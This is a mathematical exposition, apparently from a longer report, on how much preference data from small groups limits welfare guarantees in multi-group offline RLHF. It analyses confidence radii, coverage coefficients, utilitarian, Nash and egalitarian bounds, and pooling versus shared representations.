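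Unlike the single-group formula, the formula for several groups doesn't subtract the features of a reference response. Under the common design, comparisons vary along every direction and so determine all the weights, which makes $C_m$ finite without a reference. The constant $C_0$ fixes the level of the rewards. Zhu and colleagues deal with a related ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to zero.

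### How wide the confidence sets must be

Under these assumptions, all $M$ confidence sets contain the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the radius is of order

$$\Gamma \asymp \sqrt{\frac{r^2 + \dfrac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

The appendix states the theorem with an older form of this radius, but the proof there ends with the form above.

A rough calculation shows where the terms come from. The fitted weights make the recorded choices at least as probable as the true weights do. Random noise in the labels can make wrong weights fit better, but by at most about $e\sqrt{p/n}$, where $e$ is the total error in the weights and $p$ is the number of unknowns. On average, wrong weights fit the labels worse by about $\gamma e^2$, where $\gamma$ is the same number as in the single-group radius. For wrong weights to fit at least as well as the true ones, the gain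 from noise must offset this average difference, so $e^2$ can't be much larger than $p/(\gamma^2 n)$.

The shared representation determines $p$. The matrix $U$ contains $dr$ numbers and the parties' own weights add $Mr$. Leaving out $\gamma$ and other constants, and including a logarithmic factor for the search over possible directions, the squared errors of all the parties together come to about

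$$\frac{Mr + dr\log d}{n}$$

Dividing by $M$ gives the average squared error per party, $(r + dr\log d/M)/n$. This average is not enough for the method, which needs a valid confidence set for each party. One party might depend heavily on a badly estimated direction and have a much larger error than the average.

Diversity limits this problem because, when the parties' weights spread evenly over the $r$ directions, each direction has about as much evidence as $M/r$ parties would supply if they cared only about that direction. Dividing the total by $M/r$ instead of $M$ multiplies the average by $r$ and yields the terms $r^2$ and $dr^2\log d/M$ in the radius. The additional factor of $r$ comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for each party separately.

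The remaining term, $\log(M/\delta)$, arises because all $M$ confidence sets must be correct at the same time. It grows slowly with $M$, from 5.3 for 10 parties to 9.9 for 1,000 at $\delta = 0.05$. The middle term, which comes from learning the shared directions, can be much larger. With 1,000 features, three directions and 100 parties, it adds about 622 to the numerator, compared with 9 from $r^2$ and 7.6 from the logarithm.

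The theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d + \log(M/\delta)$. If the reward model has 4,000 features, every party must supply well over 4,000 comparisons before the bound applies. With that many, each party's own covariance $\Sigma_m$ lies within 10% of $\Sigma_*$ in every direction. The proof needs this to compare errors between parties.

The bound is about the worst-covered party, but this closeness means that party can't be covered much worse than the others. If every $\Sigma_m$ is within 10% of the same matrix, the largest coverage coefficient is at most $\sqrt{1.1/0.9}$, or about 1.11, times the smallest. A group whose comparisons leave out whole kinds of responses, like party 3 in the example with P and Q, doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

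Real groups rarely supply equal numbers of comparisons. Zhong and colleagues remark that when the numbers differ, the smallest party's sample size, $\min_m n_m$, replaces $n$. Suppose two parties supply 10,000 comparisons each and a third supplies 100. The radius is then the same as if all three had supplied 100, which is ten times as wide as if all three had supplied 10,000. The condition on $n$ must also hold for the smallest party, because that party's covariance has to be close to $\Sigma_*$ too.

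### From confidence sets to lost welfare

Now suppose that every confidence set does contain the true weights. No probability remains in the argument, and the rest is algebra. Let $\underline W(\pi)$ be the pessimistic score of a policy. Adding and subtracting the scores of the target policy and the chosen policy splits the suboptimality into three terms:

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{W(\pi^*) - \underline W(\pi^*)}_{\text{caution about the target}} + \underbrace{\underline W(\pi^*) - \underline W(\hat\pi)}_{\text{difference in scores}} + \underbrace{\underline W(\hat\pi) - W(\hat\pi)}_{\text{score minus truth}}$$

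The difference in scores is at most zero because the method chose the policy with the highest score. The score minus the truth is also at most zero, because the score is the lowest welfare over all the weights in the sets, which include the true weights. Only the caution about the target can be positive, so the loss is at most that term. In the example, where P is the target and the method chose Q, the three terms are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.2, which add up to the loss of 0.2.

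To bound the caution about the target, take one party at a time. Let $\tilde\theta_m$ be the weights in party $m$'s confidence set that give the target policy its lowest value. The constant $C_0$ cancels, and the gap between the party's true value and its lowest value is

$$V_m(\pi^*) - \underline V_m(\pi^*) = (\theta_m - \tilde\theta_m)^\top\bar\phi(\pi^*)$$

Inserting $\Sigma_m^{1/2}\Sigma_m^{-1/2}$ between the two factors changes nothing, since the two matrices cancel. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, then gives

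$$(\theta_m - \tilde\theta_m)^\top\bar\phi(\pi^*) \le \lVert\Sigma_m^{1/2}(\theta_m - \tilde\theta_m)\rVert\;\lVert\Sigma_m^{-1/2}\bar\phi(\pi^*)\rVert \le 2\,\Gamma\,C_m$$

The length involving $\theta_m - \tilde\theta_m$ is the root-mean-square gap between the two sets of predictions on party $m$'s own comparisons, and it is at most $2\Gamma$, as in the single-group proof. The other length is $C_m$ by definition. For parties 1, 2 and 3 in the example, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2, and the limits are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0.

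Under utilitarian welfare, the caution about the target is the average of the parties' gaps:

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} 2\,\Gamma\,C_m$$

Nash welfare needs one more step, because a geometric mean responds more strongly to changes in low values. If party $m$'s value rises by a small amount, Nash welfare rises by $W/(M V_m)$ times that amount. Provided that the confidence sets exclude weight vectors longer than $B$, every value lies between $C_0 - BL$ and $C_0 + BL$. The multiplier is therefore at most $\kappa/M$, where

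$$\kappa = \frac{C_0 + BL}{C_0 - BL}$$

The Nash loss is then at most $\kappa$ times the utilitarian limit. The published bound includes a similar dependence on $C_0$ in its constant without showing it. With $BL = 1$, choosing $C_0 = 2$ gives $\kappa = 3$, while $C_0 = 1.1$ gives $\kappa = 21$. A larger $C_0$ improves the guarantee but also makes the Nash ranking more like the utilitarian one, as in the earlier example where adding 10 to every value changed the Nash winner.

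Up to this point, the utilitarian and Nash limits depend on the average of the parties' coverage coefficients. Zhong and colleagues then replace every $C_m$ in the sum with $C^*$, the coefficient of the worst-covered party, which turns the utilitarian limit into $2\Gamma C^*$. In the example, this raises the limit from 0.93 to 2.0.

The egalitarian proof contains no such sum, because the minimum of several numbers can't change by more than the largest individual change. The proof therefore uses only the largest of the parties' gaps, which is at most $2\Gamma C^*$.

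The algebraic part of the proof needs much weaker assumptions than the statistical part. It holds for any invertible covariance matrices, however different, and for both randomised and deterministic policies. Each party can also have its own radius $\Gamma_m$, and the utilitarian limit is then the average of $2\Gamma_m C_m$. For instance, a developer could fit each party separately and use Zhu and colleagues' single-group radius, without assuming a shared representation or a common design.

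The March 2024 version of the paper measured welfare by the sum or product of the parties' values, without dividing by $M$ or taking the $M$th root, so its main bound had an extra factor of $M$. If each of 100 parties loses 0.1, the sum falls by 10 but the average falls by 0.1. Dividing the sum by $M$ or taking the $M$th root of the product doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the improvement comes from measuring the loss on a different scale.

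### Could one party gain at nobody's expense?

A policy is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. With limited data, the developer can hope for only approximate efficiency, where no alternative improves one party's value by more than a tolerance $\tau$ while leaving all the others at least as well off. Zhong and colleagues prove this for the policy chosen under Nash welfare, with a tolerance of order $M C^*\Gamma$, which is weaker than the welfare bound by a factor of $M$.

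This factor is easiest to explain with an average. Suppose the chosen policy's average is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and another policy would give one party $\tau$ more without giving any other party less. Switching would raise the average by at least $\tau/M$. That increase can't exceed $\epsilon$, so $\tau$ is at most $M\epsilon$. With 100 parties and $\epsilon = 0.05$, one party could still gain 5 without any other party losing, which is more than the entire range of values in the example with P and Q.

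Nash welfare similarly dilutes a single party's loss. Doubling one party's value doubles the product, but with 100 parties it multiplies the geometric mean by only $2^{1/100}$, an increase of about 0.7%. A policy within 0.7% of the best Nash welfare might therefore give one party half of what it could have had without reducing any other party's value. A bound on welfare alone can't rule this out, so the factor of $M$ for Nash welfare isn't due only to a loose calculation.

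Even exact Pareto efficiency would not have protected party 3. If P and Q are the only options, Q is efficient, because moving from Q back to P raises party 3's value by 1.6 but lowers the values of parties 1 and 2 by 0.5 each. A developer who wants to protect a particular group has to put that aim into the objective. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) does this by maximising a target population's utility subject to a minimum level of welfare for a protected group.

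## Why does the group with the poorest data set the bound?

One poorly covered group only partly determines how good the shared policy can be, even though the guarantee for several groups contains the worst-party coverage $C^*$ under all three welfare functions. Under utilitarian welfare, the last step of the proof makes the effect look larger than it is. Under egalitarian welfare, a group's missing data can cause a loss that no method can avoid, but this depends on the data for the group that might be worst off, which isn't always the group with the poorest data. Under Nash welfare, the effect depends on how well the target policy serves the poorly covered group.

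*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic method's guarantee depends only on how much it underestimates the optimal policy's value. With several groups, each group $m$ has its own gap between the true and pessimistic values of the target policy, $g_m = V_m(\pi^*) - \underline V_m(\pi^*)$. This gap is at most $2\Gamma_m C_m$. The welfare function determines how the gaps combine.

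### Utilitarian welfare: from an average to a maximum

Under utilitarian welfare, the gaps combine as a weighted average. If party $m$ has weight $w_m$ and the weights add up to 1, the method underestimates the target's welfare by exactly $\sum_m w_m g_m$. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of the multi-party paper, loosens the equal-weight average to a maximum in the last step of its proof.

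Suppose a majority and a minority each have their own confidence set. The majority has 2,500 comparisons that help to estimate its value for the target response, and the minority has 25. With $n$ such comparisons, a group's margin of error on that value is $4/\sqrt{n}$, where the 4 stands in for the constants in the bound. The table gives each group's current margin and the margins after two possible additions to the data.

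| Relevant comparisons (majority, minority) | Majority's margin | Minority's margin | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.96 and 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 and 25 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 and 25 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2,500 and 100 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

With the original data, the largest margin is the minority's, at 0.80. This is nearly twice the equal-weight average of 0.44 and more than seven times the population-weighted average. Doubling the majority's data adds 2,500 comparisons but lowers the equal-weight average only to 0.43. Adding 75 comparisons from the minority instead lowers it to 0.24. With unlimited majority data, the average would still be 0.40, half the minority's margin.

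The proof includes another factor of 2, so the guaranteed limits on the loss are twice the averages in the table. With equal weights and the original data, for example, the limit is 0.88.

With population weights, the majority contributes 0.077 to the average and the minority only 0.032, so the group with the poorest data no longer accounts for most of it. But this smaller bound doesn't protect the minority, because it is small due to the little weight their losses have in the average. A policy that left the minority worse off by 2 would lower this measure of welfare by only 0.08.

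The maximum can be up to $M$ times the equal-weight average, where $M$ is the number of parties. If 99 groups have 2,500 relevant comparisons each and one has 25, the average margin is 0.087, but the maximum is 0.80. A bound based on the maximum would be the same if all 100 groups had only 25 comparisons each.

Even the average margin may be too cautious, because it allows for every group's estimate being wrong in the harmful direction at once. When the developer fits each group separately, the random errors in the groups' labels are independent and partly cancel. If 100 groups have 25 relevant comparisons each, every group's margin is 0.80, and so is the average in the bound, but the random error in the average of their estimates is only about 0.08. This cancellation requires each group to have some relevant comparisons, so averaging doesn't help with a kind of response that no group has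 seen.

In another part of the same paper, the worst-covered party affects the method itself as well as the bound. Zhong and colleagues also study preferences that rewards can't represent, for instance because a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For each pair of responses to a prompt, the method averages the groups' preferences and subtracts a penalty of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\min_m n_m}}$$

where $n_m$ is the number of times group $m$ compared that pair and $L$ is a logarithmic term. Because the method averages the groups' preferences, it could safely use the average of their separate penalties instead. With 99 groups at 2,500 comparisons and one at 25, the average penalty would be about nine times smaller. The published rule can therefore steer the policy away from a response because a single group has rarely compared it.

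### Nash welfare: errors about badly served groups count for more

Even when the groups have equal weight, errors about groups with lower values affect Nash welfare more, because the multiplier $W/(M V_m)$ from the proof is larger for those groups. If the target policy is worth 4 to the majority and 1 to the minority, Nash welfare is 2. The multiplier is 0.25 for the majority and 1 for the minority, so a small error about the minority counts four times as much as an equally small error about the majority.

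The next table applies the original margins of 0.08 and 0.80 to this case and to the reverse case, in which the minority has the higher value. It assumes that the estimates are exactly right, so each pessimistic value is one margin below the truth. The last three columns show how much the method underestimates welfare.

| Majority's true value | Minority's true value | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
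|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The Nash figure in the first row comes from pessimistic values of 3.92 and 0.20, whose geometric mean is 0.89, compared with 2 for the true values. The multipliers at the true values would predict a drop of only 0.82, but the actual drop is 1.11 because the minority's multiplier rises as its value falls. In the second row, the minority's data are just as poor, but the drop is only 0.28 because the minority's value is high.

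This sensitivity has no upper limit if a group's value can approach zero. In *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) study a learner that repeatedly chooses an option for $N$ agents and sees only noisy values for the option it picks. They prove that the total loss of Nash welfare over $T$ rounds must grow at a rate of about $T^{(N-1)/N}$ in the worst case. Earlier researchers achieved a rate of $\sqrt{T}$ when measuring welfare by the product of the agents' values, which is much less sensitive near zero.

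A rough calculation explains the slow rate. Suppose one of $N$ agents has value $v$ and the others each have value 1, so Nash welfare is $v^{1/N}$. If each observation is either 0 or 1, then after $T$ rounds the learner can't reliably distinguish $v = 1/T$ from $v = 0$, but Nash welfare differs by $T^{-1/N}$ between the two cases. With ten agents, that difference is 0.50 after 1,000 rounds and 0.25 after a million.

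Zhong and colleagues' constant $C_0$ rules out such cases. In their simulation, $C_0$ is 8.5 and the rest of the reward lies between about −4.75 and 4.75, so the highest possible reward is about 3.5 times the lowest. An error about one group can therefore count at most 3.5 times as much as it would under utilitarian welfare.

### Egalitarian welfare: the group that might be worst off

Under egalitarian welfare, the published proof limits the loss by the largest gap of any party. A slightly more careful argument identifies the party whose gap matters. Let $k$ be the party with the lowest pessimistic value for the target policy. The method's score for that policy is then $\underline V_k(\pi^*)$, while the true welfare is at most $V_k(\pi^*)$, because no minimum can exceed one of its members. Therefore

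$$W(\pi^*) - \underline W(\pi^*) = \min_m V_m(\pi^*) - \underline V_k(\pi^*) \le V_k(\pi^*) - \underline V_k(\pi^*) \le 2\Gamma_k C_k$$

The limit contains only party $k$'s confidence radius and coverage coefficient. In the second row of the last table, the minority has by far the poorest data, but the majority has the lower pessimistic value, 0.92 compared with 3.20. The majority is therefore party $k$, and the method underestimates welfare by only 0.08.

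Even when the minority is party $k$, the method may underestimate egalitarian welfare by less than the minority's full gap. Suppose the target policy is worth 1 to the majority and 1.5 to the minority, and the pessimistic values are 0.92 and 0.70. Egalitarian welfare is the lower of the two groups' values, so it is 1, and the method estimates it at the minority's 0.70. The method therefore underestimates welfare by 0.30, although it underestimates the minority's value by 0.80.

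A developer can't use this refinement to decide in advance which group needs less data, because which group is party $k$ depends on the target policy and on how much each group values it. A guarantee that holds for all such values must allow for any group being party $k$, so the bound is again the maximum over groups. Poor data also make a group more likely to be party $k$, because a wide margin lowers the group's pessimistic value.

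### A loss that no method can avoid

The argument so far has concerned upper bounds, which might be loose. To find out whether a small group's data are necessary, we can compare two possible worlds that produce the same data. In both, the minority has compared response $b$ with other responses but has never compared response $a$ with anything.

| | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, in both worlds | 1 | 1 |
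| Minority, in World 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Minority, in World 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The majority's labels follow the same probabilities in both worlds because its rewards are the same. The minority's labels do too, because none of them involves $a$. Any method must therefore choose $a$ with the same overall probability $p$ in both worlds, however much data it has from the majority.

Under egalitarian welfare, the best response in World 1 is $a$, with a welfare of 1. The method's expected loss there is $(1-p)/2$, because choosing $b$ lowers welfare by 1/2. In World 0, the best response is $b$, with a welfare of 1/2, and the expected loss is $p/2$. The two losses add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. A method that uses no randomness has a loss of 1/2 in one of the worlds.

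The majority is indifferent between $a$ and $b$, so only the minority's loss counts under utilitarian welfare. If the minority has weight $w$, each loss is multiplied by $w$, and the method must lose at least $w/4$ in one of the worlds. This bound is 0.125 when $w = 0.5$ and 0.01 when $w = 0.04$. A similar calculation for Nash welfare with equal weights gives an unavoidable loss of about 0.16.

The pessimistic method chooses $b$, because the minority might value $a$ at 0. It loses nothing in World 0 and 1/2 in World 1. Tossing a coin between $a$ and $b$ would lose 1/4 in each world, which is worse than pessimism in World 0 but better in World 1. These losses are consistent with the method's guarantee, because the minority's data cover the target response only in World 0. The loss in World 1 comes from what Jin and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty, which here is due entirely to one group's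 data.

A small change to the two worlds shows what happens when the minority supplies a few comparisons instead of none. The minority now compares $a$ with $b$ $n$ times, where $n$ is at least 4, and values $a$ at $1/2 + \Delta$ in one world and $1/2 - \Delta$ in the other, with $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 25$, $\Delta$ is 0.2, and the minority prefers $a$ with probability 0.55 in the first world and 0.45 in the second. On average, $a$ wins 13.7 of the 25 comparisons in the first world and 11.3 in the second. The standard deviation of that count is about 2.5, so the labels are weak evidence about which world is real.

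More precisely, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that the method's probability of choosing $a$ can differ by at most 1/2 between the worlds. The two expected egalitarian losses then add up to at least $\Delta/2$, so one of them is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{4} = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{n}}$$

For utilitarian welfare, the limit is $w/(4\sqrt{n})$. The number of majority comparisons appears in neither formula.

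If only a share $q$ of the minority's $n_m$ comparisons are between $a$ and $b$, then $n = q n_m$. The coverage coefficient for moving from $b$ to $a$ is $C_m = 1/\sqrt{q}$, so the unavoidable egalitarian loss becomes $C_m/(4\sqrt{n_m})$. The upper bound depends on the minority's coverage and sample size in the same way, so this dependence is unavoidable. But the constants differ widely. With 25 comparisons between $a$ and $b$, the lower limit is 0.05, while the margins in the first example gave an upper limit of 1.6 on the minority's gap.

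Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a similar result for classifiers that learn from many examples of one class and few of another. They test on equal numbers from both, so each class has half of the weight, as in equal-weight utilitarian welfare. For any method, some problem leads to an error rate at least

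$$\frac{1}{600\, n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

above the best possible, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples from the rarer class. This holds even with unlimited examples of the common class. To classify a new case, the method has to judge which class is more likely to produce it, and that requires knowledge of both. The factor of 1/600 makes the limit tiny, so the result is more informative about the rate than about the size of real errors. Halving the limit takes eight times as many examples of the rarer class.

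Their experiment with image classifiers followed the same pattern. Accuracy rose sharply with more examples of the rarer classes but only slightly with more of the common ones. They also compiled results from other researchers who discarded surplus majority data before training. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, discarding 97% of the data gave 85.6% accuracy on the worst-served group, against 86.9% for the best method. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the gap was much larger, with 68.9% against 78.0%. Majority data can therefore still be useful. The lower bound applies to the worst case, where the majority's examples give no information about what is uncertain in the minority.

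### A published lower bound with identical groups

Zhong and colleagues prove that, for any method, some problem whose worst-party coverage is at most $\Lambda$ leads to a loss of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{r/n}$, where $r$ is the number of shared directions. The proof of this lower bound never includes a party that is covered worse than the others, so it does not show that the worst-covered party determines the loss.

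The multi-party construction gives all $M$ parties a copy of Zhu and colleagues' single-group construction, in which few comparisons involve a response that might be the best. Every party has the same rewards and the same dataset, down to the individual labels. Each policy therefore has the same value for every party, so the average, geometric mean and minimum of those values are equal. The largest, average and smallest coverage coefficients are also equal, so the result would be just as consistent with a bound that depended on the best-covered party.

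The argument depends on the copied labels. If the $M$ identical parties labelled their comparisons independently, a method could pool $Mn$ labels about the same rewards and reduce the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they copy the data only for this proof and assume independent datasets elsewhere.

The construction also breaks two other assumptions of the upper bound. Its parties are identical, so their weights can't spread over several shared directions, and its comparisons never vary along some directions in feature space. The lower bound holds for the broad class of problems it covers, but it doesn't show that the upper bound is tight under the upper bound's own assumptions. There is also a gap of $\sqrt{r}$ between the two bounds, which Zhong and colleagues connect to an open problem in estimating shared representations.

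Other researchers have used similar shortcuts. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) obtains a lower bound on lost egalitarian welfare for a learner that collects data as it acts. It gives all agents identical rewards, which reduces the problem to learning one reward function. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who may misreport their preferences to influence the policy. They state a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, also based on Zhu and colleagues' construction, but the bound has no term for an individual labeler's coverage. The two-world argument is much simpler than these results, but unlike them it isolates the poorly covered group.

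### Equal coverage by assumption

The upper bound is also limited by its common design, which keeps the parties' coverage coefficients so close together that replacing their average with the largest raises the bound by at most about 11%. This replacement matters much more in settings that the theorem excludes.

Under the theorem, groups' data can differ substantially only in quantity, and the smallest group's sample size sets the confidence radius for every group. In the first example, the majority has 2,500 comparisons, but this rule would still give it the minority's margin of 0.80. The equal-weight average would then also be 0.80, so switching from the maximum back to the average would not reduce it. The average returns to 0.44 only if each group's confidence radius is based on its own data.

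Their simulation also doesn't test what happens when one group's data are much poorer than the rest. Half of its 24 parties supply $n$ comparisons and half supply $2n$, so sample sizes differ only by a factor of two. Each party spreads its comparisons as evenly as possible over the same 24 pairings (eight responses to each of three prompts, all compared with one reference response), so coverage is nearly identical across parties. The method uses the radius for $n$ comparisons even for parties that supply $2n$. The simulation can still test how the method handles disagreement between groups.

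### Separate estimates for each group

A developer can allow for unequal coverage by fitting each party's weights to its own $n_m$ comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues do this, giving each labeler a separate estimate, data covariance and confidence set. They suggest regularising the covariance matrix, by adding a small multiple $\lambda_m$ of the identity matrix $I$, if it has no inverse because the labeler's comparisons never vary along some direction.

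With this change, and with Zhu and colleagues' single-group radius for each party, the two quantities in the bound become

$$\Gamma_m \asymp \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(M/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n_m} + \lambda_m B^2}$$

$$C_m = \left\lVert(\Sigma_m+\lambda_m I)^{-1/2}\left(\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v\right)\right\rVert$$

Here $B$ is the greatest possible length of a weight vector, and $v$ is the feature vector of a reference response. The term $\lambda_m B^2$ allows for the error that regularisation can introduce. If all the confidence sets contain the true weights, the welfare functions give these limits on the loss:

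| Welfare function | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $2\sum_m w_m \Gamma_m C_m$ |
| Nash | $\dfrac{2}{M}\sum_m \dfrac{\underline W(\pi^*)}{\underline V_m(\pi^*)}\,\Gamma_m C_m$ |
| Egalitarian | $2\Gamma_k C_k$, where $k$ has the lowest pessimistic value |

The Nash limit requires every pessimistic value to be positive. Its multipliers use the pessimistic values because multipliers based on the true values can understate the drop, as in the example with values of 4 and 1.

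Regularisation makes every coefficient finite, but it can't replace missing data. Suppose the target policy differs from the reference by one unit along a direction that the minority's comparisons never measure. The minority's coefficient is then $1/\sqrt{\lambda_m}$, and its radius is at least of order $B\sqrt{\lambda_m}$. In their product $\lambda_m$ cancels, and the bound on the minority's gap is at least of order $2B$, the full range of values the unknown weight could produce. More comparisons of the same kind don't reduce this bound. The two-world argument gives the same conclusion.

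Fitting each group separately determines its values only relative to $v$, so for Nash and egalitarian welfare the developer must also assume how much the reference is worth to each group.

Kleine Buening and colleagues measure welfare by the average, but their bound still contains the largest coverage coefficient. To limit the benefit of misreporting, their method combines the labelers' weights by taking medians, which adds a factor of $k$, the number of labelers, to the bound. Both the maximum and the factor of $k$ remain when all labelers have the same reward function, although a developer who knew this could pool the comparisons and use the single-group bound, which has neither. The maximum in their bound is therefore weak evidence that average welfare must depend on the worst-covered labeler.

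The main drawback of fitting groups separately is that each group must supply enough comparisons to estimate all $d$ weights. Ignoring constants and regularisation, with 1,000 features a group's confidence radius stays above 1 until the group has supplied more than 1,000 comparisons. For a group with 25 relevant comparisons, the bound would be almost uninformative unless other groups' data could help estimate its weights.

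## Can comparisons from large groups make up for those missing from small ones?

Comparisons from large groups can make up for some of those missing from small ones, because the developer can use them to learn which features of a response people care about. That leaves fewer unknowns to estimate for each small group. The developer still needs a small group's own comparisons to estimate how much it cares about each feature, unless the developer assumes that its members resemble people who supplied more data.

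### When everyone has the same reward

Pooling works best when all parties have the same reward function. Suppose one group made 5,000 comparisons between replies that differ only in detail, and another made 5,000 between replies that differ only in religious content. Neither group's data cover a target policy that adds one unit of each feature, so each group's coverage coefficient is infinite. If both groups have the same reward weights, the developer can fit one set of weights to all 10,000 comparisons. The pooled covariance is 0.5 for each feature, so the coverage coefficient is $\sqrt{1/0.5+1/0.5} = 2$, and the error scale is $2\sqrt{2/10{,}000}$, or about 0.03.

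If all groups share a reward, comparisons from any group can only add information. The bound for the pooled data is therefore never larger than the bound for the best-covered group alone, and it doesn't depend on worst-party coverage. For each direction in which the target policy moves, at least one group, no matter which, must have compared responses that differ in that direction.

Pooling comparisons fails when groups' rewards differ, even with pessimism. Suppose 98% of 10,000 comparisons between a religious and a secular reply come from a majority whose reward difference is 1, and 2% come from a minority whose difference is −1. The pooled estimate is about 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.02. Any confidence set of reasonable size around that estimate excludes the minority's true value, and more data in the same proportions would only shrink the set.

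If the groups differ only slightly, pooling may still be worthwhile. If the minority's true difference had been 0.8, the pooled estimate would be off by about 0.2, whereas an estimate from 25 of the minority's own comparisons has a standard error of about 0.43. The minority would need about 120 comparisons to get a more accurate estimate from its own data. Park and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the bias from mixing people with different preferences and the variance from fitting each reward to less data. To know whether the groups are similar enough to pool, the developer needs data from the minority or an assumption about it.

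### Shared features, separate weights

The shared representation that Zhong and colleagues assume is a middle course between pooling everything and fitting each party separately. Each party's $d$ reward weights are a combination $U\alpha_m$ of the same $r$ directions. Every party's comparisons help to estimate the directions $U$, but only party $m$'s comparisons carry information about its own weights $\alpha_m$. In their proof, the error in one party's reward is at most of the order of

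$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{r+\log(M/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{the party's own weights}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n}+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{Mn}}}_{\text{the shared features}}$$

Only the term with $M$ in the denominator shrinks substantially as more parties join. The $r^2$ term stays the same because each new party adds $r$ unknown weights along with its comparisons. Adding parties therefore can't reduce the error below a level set by $n$, the number of comparisons each party supplies.

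A small group still benefits, because $r$ weights are much easier to estimate than $d$ weights. Suppose that $d$ is 1,000, $r$ is 5 and the developer already knows the shared features exactly. A group with 25 comparisons then has an error of about 0.6, ignoring constants. If the developer instead fitted all 1,000 weights to those 25 comparisons, the error would be 6.3.

One could approach the lower figure by estimating the features from the large groups first, then fitting only the five remaining weights to the small group's data. The calculation above suggests that the small group would need enough comparisons to estimate five unknowns, while the large groups would need enough to estimate the features. Zhong and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish this, because it treats all parties alike and requires each to supply many more than $d$ comparisons.

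Shared features could also fill some gaps in a group's comparisons. Suppose that quoting scripture and offering to pray are two of the 1,000 features, and that every large group gives them equal weight. A small group has compared many replies with and without scripture, but none that offer to pray. From its own data alone, the coverage coefficient for a policy that offers to pray is infinite. If we assume the small group also weights the two features equally, its scripture comparisons determine both weights, and the coefficient falls to 1.

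The small group may differ from the large ones. Its members might like scripture but dislike offers of prayer from a machine, and none of their comparisons would reveal this. Zhong and colleagues' method allows for such differences by including weights that don't fit the shared pattern in its confidence sets. Sharing shrinks their confidence radius but doesn't change the coverage coefficient. A developer who restricted the confidence sets to the shared pattern would get a better bound, but it would be wrong if the small group was an exception.

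Shared features also can't fully replace the small group's comparisons. In the earlier example of two possible worlds, the minority values response $a$ at 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The developer can't determine which world is real from knowing which features distinguish $a$ from $b$.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) gives a stronger result for a similar model, a lemma in which every group's error shrinks with the total number of comparisons, even if the group itself supplied hardly any. The lemma can't hold in general, because if a group supplies no comparisons, its weights don't affect how well the model fits the data, so the fit can't determine them. The mistake seems to be in a step of the proof that replaces the groups' separate error vectors with a single vector. The paper's theorem that sharing features beats fitting each group separately relies on the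 same lemma, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

### How many groups the proved gain requires

Zhong and colleagues' confidence radius is $\sqrt{\frac{r^2 + dr^2\log d/M + \log(M/\delta)}{n}}$ for the joint fit and $\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(M/\delta)}{n}}$ for separate fits. The table gives both numerators for $d = 1{,}000$, $r = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, leaving out constants.

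| Parties | Term for learning the features | Joint fit, whole bracket | Separate fits, whole bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,454 | 3,486 | 1,007 |
| 500 | 345 | 380 | 1,009 |
| 5,000 | 35 | 71 | 1,012 |

With 50 parties, the bound for the joint fit is worse than the bound for separate fits. The two are equal at about 180 parties, which is slightly more than $r^2\log d$. With 5,000 parties, the joint fit needs about one-fourteenth as many comparisons per party as separate fits for the same radius.

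Even then, the theorem doesn't help groups with few comparisons. It requires each party to supply many more than $d$ comparisons, so 5,000 parties would have to supply well over 5 million in total. A group with more than 1,000 comparisons can already make a rough estimate of its 1,000 weights by itself, while a group with 25 gets no guarantee from the theorem. The published bound also uses the smallest group's sample size for the shared features, even though the large groups could have estimated those well.

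The need for 180 parties is probably an artefact of the proof. With 50 parties, separate fits have 50,000 unknown weights, while the joint fit has about 5,200 (5,000 for the features and 250 for the parties' own weights, less a few redundant ones). So the joint fit should be far more accurate on average. Zhong and colleagues' intermediate bound on the average squared error is already slightly better for the joint fit, with a bracket of about 696 instead of 1,000. The bracket grows to 3,486 when they turn the average into a guarantee for every party.

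### When only the small group cares about a feature

The step from an average to a guarantee for every party depends on the diversity condition. Zhong and colleagues measure diversity with the matrix

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\alpha_m^\top$$

Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the parties care, on average, about each shared direction. The condition requires the largest eigenvalue to be at most a constant multiple of the smallest.

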